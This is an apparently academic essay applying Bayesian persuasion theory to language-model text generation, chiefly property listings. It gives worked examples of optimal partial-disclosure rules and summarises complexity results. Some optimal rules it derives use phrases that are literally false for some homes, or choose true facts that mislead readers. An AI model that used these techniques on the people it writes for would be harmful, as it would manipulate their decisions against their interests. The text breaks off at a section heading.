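# Bayesian Persuasion as a Design Principle for Text Generation with Language Models

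## What Bayesian persuasion is and how a text generator fits the model

Bayesian persuasion is a model in economic theory of how an informed sender can influence a receiver's decision by choosing what the receiver gets to learn. The receiver, or reader, knows the sender's rule for deciding what to reveal and interprets each message accordingly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* and showed that the sender can often gain even when the reader knows this rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) lists later applications, including school grading, bank stress tests and the deployment of traffic police.

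Since 2024, researchers have also used Bayesian persuasion to organise systems in which a language model writes persuasive text, such as a property listing, a recommendation or an argument for a claim. Bayesian persuasion replaces the vague instruction "write persuasively" with an optimisation problem that has a known solution in simple cases. Those cases have only a handful of possible facts and messages, whereas a listing is a page of prose, so it matters which parts of the persuasion model apply to generated text.

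### The pieces of the model and the order of play

The state, ω, is the set of facts that the message can depend on and that the reader cannot see. For a home listing, it would be the home's true attributes, such as floor area or distance to the station. The reader starts with a prior, μ₀, which is a probability for each possible state. In the basic model, the sender has the same prior. A signaling scheme, or disclosure rule, specifies π(s | ω), the probability of each message s when the state is ω. After reading s, the reader holds a posterior, a revised probability for each state, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff under it. The sender's payoff depends on that action and possibly on the state.

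Kamenica sets out the order of play in six steps:

1. The sender chooses a signaling scheme.
2. The reader observes which scheme the sender chose.
3. Chance draws the state from the prior.
4. Chance draws a message, using the probabilities that the scheme gives for that state.
5. The reader sees the message.
6. The reader acts.

The first two steps carry most of the weight. The sender settles the rule before the facts are in, and the reader knows the rule, so the reader can work backwards from the message to the facts with Bayes' rule:

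posterior of ω after s = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) ÷ Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′), summing over all states ω′

The numerator is the probability that the state is ω and the message is s, and the denominator is the overall probability of s. The formula has no term for the wording of s, which is harmless in most of economics but awkward when the messages are text.

### The recommendation letter

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts 60 percent of the time. *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (Dughmi, 2017) adapts the example to an academic adviser writing letters for graduating students, which suits text generation better because the message is a piece of writing.

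One student in three is strong and the rest are weak. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one and gets 0 by hiring nobody. The adviser gets 1 if the employer hires the student and 0 otherwise. Both know the one-in-three figure, but only the adviser knows whether the student is strong.

If the adviser writes nothing informative, the employer's expected payoff from hiring is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the employer hires nobody and the adviser gets 0. If the adviser tells the truth about everyone, the employer hires exactly the strong students and the adviser's expected payoff is 1/3.

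The adviser can double that by recommending every strong student and tossing a fair coin to decide whether to recommend each weak one. This gives the following probabilities.

| | Letter recommends | Letter does not recommend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student is strong | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Student is weak | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Employer's belief that the student is strong | 1/2 | 0 | |

Two-thirds of the students get a recommendation, and half of those are strong. The employer's average payoff from hiring a recommended student is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, the same as from not hiring. In the model, an indifferent reader does what the sender prefers, so the employer hires and the adviser gets 2/3 on average. Without this tie-breaking rule, the adviser would recommend slightly fewer than half of the weak students and get slightly less than 2/3, as in Dughmi's statement of the result.

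The employer knows that most students are weak and that the adviser recommends half of the weak ones, so the recommendations don't deceive the employer. The employer still hires two-thirds of all students because no single hire is worse in expectation than a pass. The adviser can't recommend a larger share of the weak students without losing these hires. If the adviser recommended 60 percent of them, a recommended student would be strong with a probability of only about 0.45, and the employer would stop hiring altogether. If the adviser recommended everyone, the employer's belief that a recommended student is strong would stay at one in three.

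Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this scheme hold much more widely, under mild conditions. When the reader takes the action the sender likes least, the reader is certain it is right. In the example, every strong student gets a recommendation, so a student without one must be weak. When the reader does what the sender wants while still unsure of the state, the reader is at the point of indifference, because if the reader were any more convinced, the sender could have recommended more weak students.

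### From letters to beliefs

The problem is easier to analyze in terms of the beliefs the letters produce. The employer's posterior is 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which is the prior. This equality holds under any scheme. Multiplying each posterior by the probability of its message cancels the denominator of Bayes' rule and leaves π(s | ω) μ₀(ω). Summing over all messages then gives μ₀(ω), because the scheme's probabilities for any one state sum to one. Economists call the requirement that posteriors average to the prior Bayes plausibility. No disclosure rule can therefore raise a reader's opinion on average, so letters that raise the employer's belief about some students must lower it about others.

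The converse makes the idea useful for design. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can produce any collection of posteriors that averages to the prior, and their proof shows how. To produce the posterior μₛ with overall frequency τₛ, the sender sends message s in state ω with probability μₛ(ω) τₛ ÷ μ₀(ω). For a weak student and a target belief of 1/2, that gives (1/2 × 2/3) ÷ 2/3 = 1/2, which is the same coin toss as before.

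So the sender can choose beliefs first and work out the messages afterwards. In the example, the adviser's payoff is 0 when the employer's belief that the student is strong is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If a scheme splits the prior into two beliefs, a straight line joins the points on the payoff graph at those beliefs, and the scheme's expected payoff is the line's height at the prior. The best line runs from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1), and its height at the prior of 1/3 is 2/3. Doing this for every prior gives the smallest concave function that is never below the payoff graph, which here is 2μ for beliefs μ up to 1/2 and 1 above that. Finding this function is called concavification, and its height at the prior is the most the sender can get from any scheme. If the payoff graph is concave, the sender does best to reveal nothing, and if it is convex, to reveal everything. The adviser's graph is neither,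 which is why the best letters are only partly truthful.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the technique in the 1960s, before the model existed. They did so for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American conduct in arms talks might reveal the nature of the American arsenal. By Kamenica's account, the technique was then used for about half a century to analyse repeated games. Its practical weakness is that it relies on plotting the payoff, which nobody can do for more than two or three states. A home with only ten yes-or-no attributes has 1,024 states.

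### Recommendations that the reader will follow

The problem can also be solved without a drawing, as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program relies on the fact that the sender never needs more messages than the reader has actions. If several letters all lead the employer to hire, the adviser can replace them with a single letter that reads "hire". The employer's belief after reading the new letter is a weighted average of the beliefs after the old ones. Hiring was the best choice under each of those beliefs, so it is also the best choice under the average, and the adviser's payoff stays the same.

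The scheme then consists of recommended actions, and the thing to check is that the reader would want to follow them. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, call this condition obedience. Let p be the probability that the adviser recommends a strong student and q the probability for a weak one. The adviser's problem is to

maximise (1/3)p + (2/3)q

subject to (1/3)p − (2/3)q ≥ 0, with p and q between 0 and 1.

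The obedience constraint for "hire" requires that the employer gain at least as much as it loses by hiring all the students who get the good letter, which simplifies to q ≤ p/2. The matching constraint for "do not hire" holds automatically in this example. The solution is p = 1 and q = 1/2, with a payoff of 2/3.

In general the program has one variable for each pair of state and action. Writing u for the reader's payoff, obedience requires for every recommended action a and every alternative a′ that

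Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] ≥ 0, summing over all states ω.

The reader compares actions using the posterior, which has the overall probability of the message in its denominator. Because that denominator is the same for every action, multiplying through by it leaves a condition that is linear in the scheme, as Bergemann and Morris point out. The program is easy to write down, but Dughmi calls solving it impractical unless the prior covers a small number of states that can be listed explicitly. Combinations of a few dozen property attributes produce far too many states for that.

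### The ceiling on acceptance

Much persuasive text aims at a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to book a viewing. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) studies readers who leave a safe default only if the probability of a favourable state reaches some threshold T. With one favourable state, whose prior probability μ₀ is below T, no scheme can bring about acceptance more often than

μ₀ ÷ T.

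The posteriors average to μ₀, the ones that lead to acceptance are at least T, and the others are at least zero, so the probability of acceptance cannot exceed μ₀/T. The sender reaches this maximum by producing only the beliefs 0 and T. The maximum is 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3 for the recommendation letter and 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 for the courtroom. If the prior is already at least T, the reader accepts by default and the sender has no reason to write anything informative. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) derives an equivalent formula for a principal who wants an agent to try the option that currently looks worse.

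The threshold strongly affects how often persuasion can succeed. An employer who wanted to be 90 percent sure before hiring would hire at most 37 percent of the students, however the adviser wrote the letters. Bergemann and Morris consider a government that wants a firm to invest. The good and bad states are equally likely, and a firm that invests gains x, less than 1, in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. The firm invests only if it believes the probability of the good state is at least 1/(1 + x), so the government can get it to invest at most (1 + x)/2 of the time, or 77.5 percent for x = 0.55, the value in their graphs. They then give the firm its own evidence, which is right with probability r and visible to the government. The government's influence shrinks as r rises and disappears when r reaches 1, but at r = 0.6 it has lost none of it, because evidence that weak would not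 change the firm's decision by itself.

The ceiling is an average over states, so it does not limit how convincing a single letter can be. It also assumes a reader who starts from the stated prior and updates by Bayes' rule. Under those assumptions, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game, so a sender with less power to commit faces the same ceiling or a lower one. The ceiling should therefore be a useful check on experiments with text generators. If readers say yes more often than μ₀ ÷ T, either the experimenter has the wrong prior or threshold, or the readers are not updating as the model assumes, because cleverer selection of facts cannot push the rate above the ceiling.

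### A language model as a signaling scheme

A language model takes the prompt and the text generated so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a stop marker.

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, write it this way for a model in the role of sender:

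π(m | ω, c) = π(m₁ | ω, c) × π(m₂ | ω, c, m₁) × π(m₃ | ω, c, m₁, m₂) × …

Here m₁, m₂ and so on are the tokens of the message m, and c is the rest of the prompt, which in their case includes the prior, both parties' payoffs and the reader's possible actions.

If everything except the facts is fixed, including the model's weights, the instructions and the sampling settings, then each possible set of facts gives every possible text a definite probability. The definition of a signaling scheme requires nothing more, so the fit is more than an analogy. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes a signaling scheme as an algorithm that takes in a state, may use internal randomness and outputs a signal. A prompt with a slot for the facts turns a language model into such an algorithm, and changing the instructions generally produces a different one.

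Suppose half the homes in a town are on quiet streets and half are on busy ones, and a listing generator includes the phrase "quiet street" for 90 percent of the homes on quiet streets and 30 percent of those on busy ones. A reader who knows those rates should give the phrase a 75 percent chance of being true. If someone then edits the prompt to ask for more enthusiasm, and the phrase starts appearing in 80 percent of the busy-street listings, that chance falls to 53 percent, even for listings that the edit did not alter.

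Every prompt defines a signaling scheme, but that does not mean the scheme is close to optimal or that anyone can compute what a reader should conclude from a given text. Bayes' rule requires the probability of that text under every possible set of facts, and any particular page of prose has a tiny probability under all of them. *AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for writing property listings that treats a home's recorded attributes as the state, selling points such as "bright room" as signals, and the mapping from attributes to selling points as a signaling scheme. The paper uses the theory as motivation and explicitly disclaims any formal guarantee about the language model. Its mapping is learned from existing listings and captures how strongly a home's attributes support a selling point in ordinary usage, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender chooses the mapping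 to serve its own interests.

### Who sends, what the reader knows, and what counts as one message

There are at least two candidates for the sender when a language model writes the text, the model and whoever deploys it. Cheng and You treat the model as the sender. Its prompt contains the payoffs and the true state, and training adjusts its weights to raise the sender's payoff. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) places the choice of strategy in the prompt and searches over prompts for a good strategy. If the strategy is chosen through the prompt, the natural sender is whoever deploys the system, such as a brokerage that settles on one prompt and then generates thousands of listings. The brokerage can be the sender even if nobody there has looked at most of the homes, because, as Bergemann and Morris observe, a designer does not need to know the state so long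 as the messages can depend on it. They compare the designer to a doctor who chooses a diagnostic test without knowing the patient's condition. Treating the deployer as the sender also fits the timing in Bayesian persuasion, because the prompt is written before the facts about any particular home arrive. It fits less well if someone rewrites the prompt for each home after seeing the facts.

Commitment requires the sender to bind itself to a disclosure rule before seeing the state, and the reader to know that rule. A fixed prompt binds the sender, at least until someone edits it, but doesn't inform the reader. Kamenica's example of a school's grading policy works because the public knows how the school assigns grades. But hardly anyone looking for a home knows how often a given generator describes a busy street as quiet. Dughmi suggests that an operator could publish the source code of its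 scheme and let readers verify it over time with statistical tests or audits, while *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) proposes that the persuader explain its rule within the conversation. In Cheng and You's training set-up, the model that plays the reader receives the message, the prior, its own payoffs and the list of actions, but not the sender's rule, so it has to estimate how the sender chooses its messages.

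Economists have separate models for senders who cannot commit in this way. In cheap talk, the sender can send any message, true or false, whatever the facts are. In verifiable disclosure, the sender may leave facts out, but every statement must be true. The adviser's scheme would fail as cheap talk, because an adviser free to choose would recommend every weak student too, and the employer would learn to ignore the letters.

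It is also unclear when two texts count as the same message. In the theory, signals are what Dughmi calls "abstract objects", with no meaning apart from how the scheme uses them. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, also note that only the posterior affects the outcome. Two letters are therefore the same message if the ratio of a letter's probability for a strong student to its probability for a weak one is the same for both, even if one is warm and the other curt. A coarser grouping treats all letters that lead the employer to hire as one message. The first grouping requires the generator's probabilities in every state and the second requires the reader's reaction to every text, and a designer working with raw text starts with neither. Li and colleagues regard the unlimited space of natural-language signals as a basic obstacle that makes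 the classical solution concepts fail, and they avoid it by searching over a small set of prompts.

Real readers also rely on the ordinary meanings of words. Someone who reads "quiet street" probably takes it to mean a quiet street, with some discount for salesmanship, and does not calculate anyone's error rate. A sentence that appears in every listing, whatever the home is like, gives a Bayesian reader no information but may still change how a person sees the home. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by dividing the communication in two. Wording that does not depend on the state, which the paper calls framing, sets the reader's starting belief, and only what varies with the state counts as a signal. In the paper's example, a clothing brand uses one slogan for a whole product line and sets a different discount for each product,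 so the two parts are easy to tell apart. A language model mixes them within single sentences, so anyone applying the division to a finished listing has to judge, phrase by phrase, which words would have appeared whatever the facts.

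## Computing which features to reveal and which to withhold

Before anyone can compute a disclosure rule for a text generator, they have to put the reader's decision into numbers. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. List the states and how likely the reader thinks each one is.
2. List the reader's possible actions and the reader's payoff from each action in each state.
3. Write down the sender's payoffs in the same way.
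4. Decide which texts will count as the same message.
5. Solve for the probability of each message in each state.
6. Turn those probabilities into instructions about what a text should mention and what it should leave out.

The list of states can be shorter than it seems. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a designer can define the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run. If a brokerage has only a database record for each home, the record is the state, and the buyer's payoff is averaged over anything the record leaves out. The designer can also merge records if the differences between them don't affect either side's payoffs.

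### A listing with four kinds of home

Suppose a home is on a quiet or noisy street and is either renovated or not. A buyer reads the listing and decides whether to visit. Staying away is worth 0 to the buyer, and a visit is worth the amounts below. The seller gets 1 from a visit, whatever the home's features, and 0 otherwise.

| Street | Renovated | Probability | Buyer's gain from a visit | Probability × gain |
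|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Yes | 0.2 | +2 | +0.40 |
| Quiet | No | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| Noisy | Yes | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Noisy | No | 0.3 | −2 | −0.60 |

The last column makes any rule easy to check. After reading a message, the buyer adds up the entries for the kinds of home that get it, counting half an entry if only half the homes of that kind do, and visits if the total is zero or more. The four entries sum to −0.25, so a buyer who learns nothing stays away.

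Under full disclosure, the buyer visits only the quiet homes. The seller gets more visits if the listing states only whether the home is renovated. The renovated homes have a total of +0.25, so the buyer visits all of them, including those on noisy streets. The buyer no longer visits the quiet, unrenovated homes, because the listing doesn't distinguish them from unrenovated homes on noisy streets.

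A single phrase that is true of every home except the worst kind, such as "quiet street or recent renovation", does better still. The buyer's total across the three kinds of home it covers is +0.35, so the buyer would still visit if the seller also used the phrase for a few of the worst homes. Using it for all of them would lower that total by 0.6, so the seller can use it for 0.35 ÷ 0.6, or about 58 percent, of them.

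| Rule | Share of homes visited | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| State only whether the home is renovated | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One phrase for every home except the worst kind | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| The same phrase, also for 58 percent of the worst homes | 0.875 | 0 |

The last rule is optimal for the seller. It brings more than twice as many visits as full disclosure and leaves the buyer no better off than with no listing.

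### Why the order follows the buyer's loss

The quiet homes give the buyer an expected gain of 0.5, and each visit to a noisy home uses up some of it. The seller therefore gets the most visits by starting with the noisy homes where the buyer loses least per visit. The buyer loses 0.5 by visiting a noisy, renovated home and 2 by visiting one of the worst homes. If the seller started with the worst homes, the gain would be used up after 0.25 of extra visits, for a total of only 0.65.

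Babichenko and colleagues call this the knapsack method, after the problem of packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited capacity. The seller sorts the states by the reader's payoff, adds them from highest to lowest until the reader's expected payoff reaches zero, and includes only a fraction of the last state.

A short calculation proves that no other rule can beat 0.875, however many messages it uses. For each kind of home, let p be its probability, g the buyer's gain and x the share of such homes that the buyer visits. A buyer who visits only when it is worthwhile never loses on average, so Σ p g x is at least zero. Adding half of it to the share of visits therefore cannot make that share smaller:

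Σ p x ≤ Σ p x (1 + g/2)

The bracket equals 2, 1.25, 0.75 and 0 for the four kinds of home, from best to worst. The right-hand side is largest when x is 1 for the first three kinds, which gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.875. The "half" is 1 divided by the buyer's loss on the worst homes. It is also the rate at which visits increase with the buyer's budget, so an extra 0.1 in the budget would give the seller another 0.05 of visits.

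If some visits are worth more to the seller than others, the ranking should use the seller's payoff per unit of the buyer's loss. Suppose the worst homes are so hard to sell that a visit to one is worth 5. Their ratio is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, against 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 for the noisy, renovated homes, so the worst homes should come first. The probabilities cancel out of this ratio, as *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) points out, so the prior determines where the seller stops but not the order. The order can also depend on the prior if the reader's beliefs move only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior, because the buyer's loss in each state then depends on the whole prior.

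### What a fixed list of features cannot do

The simplest instruction for a generator is a fixed list of attributes to report for every home. With two attributes, there are four such lists. Reporting neither attribute brings no visits, reporting only the street brings 0.4, reporting only the renovation brings 0.5, and reporting both brings 0.4.

The seller does better by choosing which attributes to reveal for each home. If listings for renovated homes say "renovated" and nothing about the street, while all other listings report both attributes, the buyer visits 0.7 of the homes. No rule without randomness can do better, because even all the quiet homes together, at +0.5, cannot offset all of the worst homes, at −0.6. To get the remaining 0.175, the seller has to reveal different attributes for identical homes.

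The random draw is partly an artefact of having only four kinds of home. Kamenica notes that when the states form a continuum and the reader has finitely many actions, the sender can do just as well without randomness. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a buyer visits if the expected quality is at least 0.75. Under full disclosure, buyers visit 25 percent of homes. If the sender uses a single phrase for every home above 0.5, buyers visit 50 percent, because the average quality of those homes is exactly 0.75. A database with noise levels in decibels and renovation dates comes close to this case. The cutoff would still apply to the home's overall value to the buyer, which no single attribute measures, so a fixed list of attributes would fall short.

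Under the optimal rule in the four-home example, one in five of the homes with the phrase (0.175 out of 0.875) is on a noisy street and unrenovated, so the phrase is literally false of them. A buyer who knows the rule will allow for this, but one who takes the phrase literally expects to gain 0.5 per visit and on average gains nothing. A requirement that every statement be true would rule out the phrase. The seller could instead write "worth a visit", which recommends the same homes without making a factual claim.

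Like the adviser's letters, the rule leaves little room for error. If the generator gives the phrase to 60 percent of the worst homes instead of 58, the buyer's total falls to −0.01 and the visits stop. At 50 percent, the seller still gets visits to 0.85 of the homes, and the buyer gains 0.05. Babichenko and colleagues note that, in general, a cutoff stricter than the optimal one still persuades a yes-or-no reader. A designer who is unsure of the numbers should therefore give the phrase to fewer of the worst homes than the calculated optimum.

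Real buyers are unlikely to calculate their best action exactly. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) studies readers who may take any action that is not much worse than their best one. One message per action may no longer be enough for these readers. In some problems with only two actions and three states, using more messages gives the sender at least twice the utility.

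### Turning the rule into instructions

For the listing, the instructions would be roughly to include the phrase if the home is on a quiet street or renovated, to include it with probability 0.58 if the home is neither, and to say nothing else about the street or the renovation. Ordinary code should probably make the random draw and pass the result to the language model, because a model prompted to include the phrase "58 percent of the time" may not come close to that rate.

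The third instruction matters as much as the other two. Suppose the generator adds "new kitchen" to the listings of renovated homes to make them livelier. Buyers can now split the homes with the original phrase into two groups. The renovated ones have a total of +0.25, so buyers visit them. The others combine the quiet, unrenovated homes (+0.10) with 58 percent of the worst ones (−0.35), so buyers stay away. Visits fall from 0.875 to 0.5, the same level "new kitchen" would have produced alone. Photographs of an old kitchen would have much the same effect. The designer has to make sure that no other detail splits the group this way, which is hard in a page of prose.

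AI Realtor uses a simpler test, treating a selling point as usable if the home's attributes support it with a score of at least 0.5 out of 1. Wu and colleagues chose that cutoff by comparing the results for values from 0.1 to 0.9 with human annotations. It determines whether a claim fits the home, while the seller's cutoff in the example depends on how much the buyer would lose by visiting, so the two could easily give different results for the same home.

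### When to reveal everything or nothing

Silence is optimal if the reader already does what the sender likes best. That would be true here if a visit to one of the worst homes lowered the buyer's utility by 1 instead of 2, because the four entries would then add up to +0.05.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give a more general test of whether disclosure helps the sender. Suppose the sender privately came to hold some belief about the state. Silence is optimal if there is no belief the sender would want to share rather than let the reader act on the prior. If there is such a belief, and the reader strictly prefers the default action at the prior, some disclosure beats silence. The listing meets both conditions, since the buyer clearly prefers to stay away and the seller would gladly reveal that a street is quiet.

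Full disclosure is rarely best for a seller who wants the buyer to visit whether the home is good or bad. As long as the buyer gains any surplus from visiting good homes, the seller can describe some bad homes the same way and still get visits to both. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when the buyer only just breaks even on the homes worth visiting.

Full disclosure is optimal when the seller's interests match the buyer's. Suppose an agent gains 1 from showing a home the buyer will like and loses 1 from a wasted viewing. Under full disclosure, the buyer takes the agent's preferred action in every state.

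How much to reveal also depends on how the sender's payoff changes with the reader's response. Suppose a home is worth $100,000 or $200,000 with equal probability, and the buyer offers exactly its expected value. The average offer is $150,000 under every disclosure rule, so a seller who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer any of them. A risk-averse seller, whose payoff is concave in the offer, should reveal nothing and take a certain $150,000. An agent whose commission rate rises with the price has a convex payoff and should reveal everything.

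Partial disclosure is most useful when the reader has only a few possible actions, because the sender can then make the reader's belief less favorable without changing the action. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that the gain from persuasion may become arbitrarily small as the number of possible actions grows. A carefully computed disclosure rule therefore probably helps a generator more when readers make a yes-or-no decision than when they give a rating out of 100.

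### Dozens of attributes

Thirty yes-or-no attributes make more than a billion possible homes, far too many for the linear program. When the buyer faces a yes-or-no decision about one home, the designer can instead take a sample of past listings, estimate the buyer's gain from each home, sort the homes from best to worst, and go down the list until the running total of the gains reaches zero. The gain at that point is the cutoff for new homes. The work grows with the size of the sample, not the number of possible homes. The difficult part is the statistical problem of estimating the buyer's gain from thirty attributes.

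The complexity results of Dughmi and Xu mostly concern problems that are large for a different reason, which is that the reader has many options. Suppose a buyer will visit one of ten homes, each of which could be any of the four kinds. There are then 4¹⁰ states, or about a million, even though each home has only two attributes.

In their example, an adviser recommends one of two stocks, each equally likely to have a low, moderate or high short-term return. The client wants the highest short-term return, but the adviser cares about the long run, when only moderate stocks do well. If the adviser reveals nothing or everything, the client ends up with a moderate stock one time in three. The adviser does better by recommending the moderate stock whenever there is exactly one and choosing at random otherwise. The client still does best to follow the advice, and gets a moderate stock five times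 in nine.

How hard it is to find such a rule depends on how the options relate to one another:

- If the options are independent draws from the same distribution, Dughmi and Xu give an algorithm for the optimal rule whose running time is polynomial in the number of options and kinds. They also give a simpler rule that labels each option "high" or "low" without looking at the others. When payoffs are not negative, it guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible payoff. A generator could therefore write each listing separately without losing too much.
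- If the options are independent but come from different distributions, such as homes in ten different neighbourhoods, computing the sender's best payoff exactly is #P-hard. Kamenica illustrates this class of problem with the task of counting every route on which a travelling salesman could stay below a given mileage. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether an algorithm could produce good recommendations case by case without computing that payoff.
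- If the options are related in arbitrary ways, an algorithm can mix the actual case into a random sample of other cases, solve the linear program for the sample and send the message that the solution assigns to the actual case. The sample size it needs does not depend on the number of states.

The third result is the most encouraging for a system with many attributes, but the rule is only approximately optimal, and a reader who follows its recommendation may lose up to a small amount ε in payoff. The guarantee also requires many samples. With payoffs between −1 and 1, two actions and ε = 0.1, the sample size in Dughmi and Xu's theorem is about 45 million cases. That is a worst-case figure, and the sorting method takes far less computation for a yes-or-no reader. Some approximation is unavoidable, however, because Dughmi and Xu prove that no algorithm working from a bounded number of samples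 can guarantee both exact obedience and a payoff close to the optimum, even with two actions and two states.

### Choosing which true facts to mention

All of these methods end in a recommendation, such as "visit this home". A generator that persuades by choosing which attributes to mention faces a harder problem, because it cannot group states as it likes. *Revenue Maximization via Hiding Item Attributes* (Guo and Deligkas, 2013) studies a website that auctions an advertising slot and can hide some of a visitor's attributes from the bidders. Hiding location puts all teenage men in one group, wherever they live, but hiding attributes cannot create a group such as "teenage men in the US or adult women elsewhere". The paper proves that finding the most profitable way to hide attributes is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard even if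 the website can list every combination of attributes, so the difficulty does not come from the number of states alone.

Allowing random rules makes such problems easier to solve. For the same kind of auction, *Send Mixed Signals* (Miltersen and Sheffet, 2012) shows that a linear program finds the best random rule in polynomial time, while finding the best rule without randomness is NP-hard. The random rule can also earn twice as much. Similarly, the seller writing the listing only has to sort the groups if they can include a fraction of the last one. If they must include all of a group or none of it, they may have to search through combinations.

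Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, considers a sender who picks true facts to push a reader's belief above a threshold. The reader believes the facts without considering why the sender chose them. Checking whether a given selection works is easy, but Wojtowicz argues that finding one that works is NP-hard, because each new fact can change what the others imply. The printed proof wrongly treats sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped, but the conclusion still holds. To see why, suppose each fact rules out some unfavourable possibilities but also a little of the favourable one. The sender then has to rule out as many unfavourable possibilities as the facts allow, using as few facts as possible, and this task includes the NP-hard set cover problem as a special case. If each fact affects the reader's belief independently of the others,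 the problem becomes easy because the sender can mention every fact that helps.

The problem is harder still when readers think about how the features were selected. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) compare these readers with ones who ignore the selection, in a setting where the sender and the reader want the same thing and the sender may reveal at most k features. For example, a sender who may reveal one of two yes-or-no facts could reveal the first when they agree and the second when they differ. A reader who knows this rule can work out both facts, while a reader who ignores the selection learns only the revealed one. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for readers who know it is NP-hard even with k = 1, because what a reader can infer from a revealed feature depends on what the sender would reveal in every other case.

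For readers who ignore the selection, the sender can treat each home separately and try every set of up to k features. With 43 features and k = 3, there are only 13,288 sets. With k = 10, there are about 1.9 billion sets of exactly ten, so Guo and Spiess also test a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the reader's estimate for that home and stops when no feature helps.

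When the features are yes-or-no and independent, the method amounts to reporting whatever is most surprising. Suppose half of all homes have a balcony, 90 percent have a garage, and a listing has room for one feature. If every listing must cover the same feature, it should state whether the home has a balcony, because that is the more uncertain of the two. If the choice can vary by home, the listing for a home without a garage should report that instead.

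Guo and Spiess tested the method on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, using a simulated reader. Greedily choosing up to ten features per home cut the reader's error by more than half compared with a fixed list. It also led to less error than revealing all 43 features, because some true details pulled the reader's estimate in the wrong direction. A seller whose interests differ from the buyer's could use the same search to maximize their own payoff instead of minimizing the reader's error. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a sender could deceive readers this way without misstating any feature.

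## What a limit on the number of messages costs the sender

The sender never needs more messages than the reader has actions, so two are enough for the seller in the four-home example. The sender also never needs more messages than there are states, which follows from a geometric argument. A generator that can write billions of different listings can therefore produce far more than the seller needs.

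A shortage arises only if the format allows fewer messages than both of these numbers. A limit on length rarely causes one, since three words from a vocabulary of 1,000 make a billion combinations. A template can cause one if it makes the generator pick a single label from a fixed menu, such as a letter grade or a "top pick" badge. But each added slot multiplies the number of possible messages, so a template with three slots and four options for each allows 64.

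### The best payoff with k messages

Aybas and Turkel's *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, in its June 2026 version, works out what a sender can achieve with at most k messages. Each message produces one belief, so the sender chooses up to k beliefs that average to the prior. If û(μ) is the sender's payoff when the reader holds belief μ, the sender's value is

V(k) = the largest possible Σ τᵢ û(μᵢ), subject to Σ τᵢ μᵢ = μ₀, with at most k beliefs in the sum.

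Finding this value for every prior is k-concavification. Ordinary concavification is the same calculation without the cap on the number of beliefs.

With two messages, the two resulting beliefs must lie on a straight line through the prior, one on each side of it. The sender can therefore treat the two ends of each such line as the only states, solve that two-state problem by ordinary concavification, and choose the line with the highest payoff. With three messages, the sender chooses a plane instead. In effect, the sender first decides which distinctions the messages can express and then how much to reveal about them.

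### How much one more message can add

Aybas and Turkel prove a bound that holds for every persuasion problem. If the sender's lowest possible payoff is 0 and k is at least 2, then

V(k + 1) − V(k) ≤ 2/(k − 1) × V(k).

| Messages available (k) | Most that one more can add, as a share of V(k) | Most that losing it again can cost, as a share of V(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |
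| 11 | 20% | 17% |
| 21 | 10% | 9% |

To see why, take the best scheme with k + 1 messages and arrange the messages in a circle. Merging two neighbours gives a scheme with k messages, and there are k + 1 pairs of neighbours. Each original message belongs to two of those pairs, so it is unchanged in k − 1 of the k + 1 merged schemes. The merged message may lead the reader to do what the sender likes least, but the sender's payoff from it is still at least 0. The average payoff of the merged schemes is therefore at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) times V(k + 1). The best k-message scheme does at least as well as this average, and rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

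Applying the bound repeatedly shows that going from k to m messages can multiply the payoff by at most m(m − 1) ÷ [k(k − 1)]. Going from five to ten messages, for example, can multiply it by at most 4.5.

The bound limits how much the best scheme with k + 1 messages can gain over the best scheme with k. A generator that uses its eleven categories badly could gain much more than 20 percent from a twelfth, although it could probably gain as much by using the eleven better. The bound also does not limit the gain from a second message, because 2/(k − 1) is infinite when k is 1.

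### Three repairs and two labels

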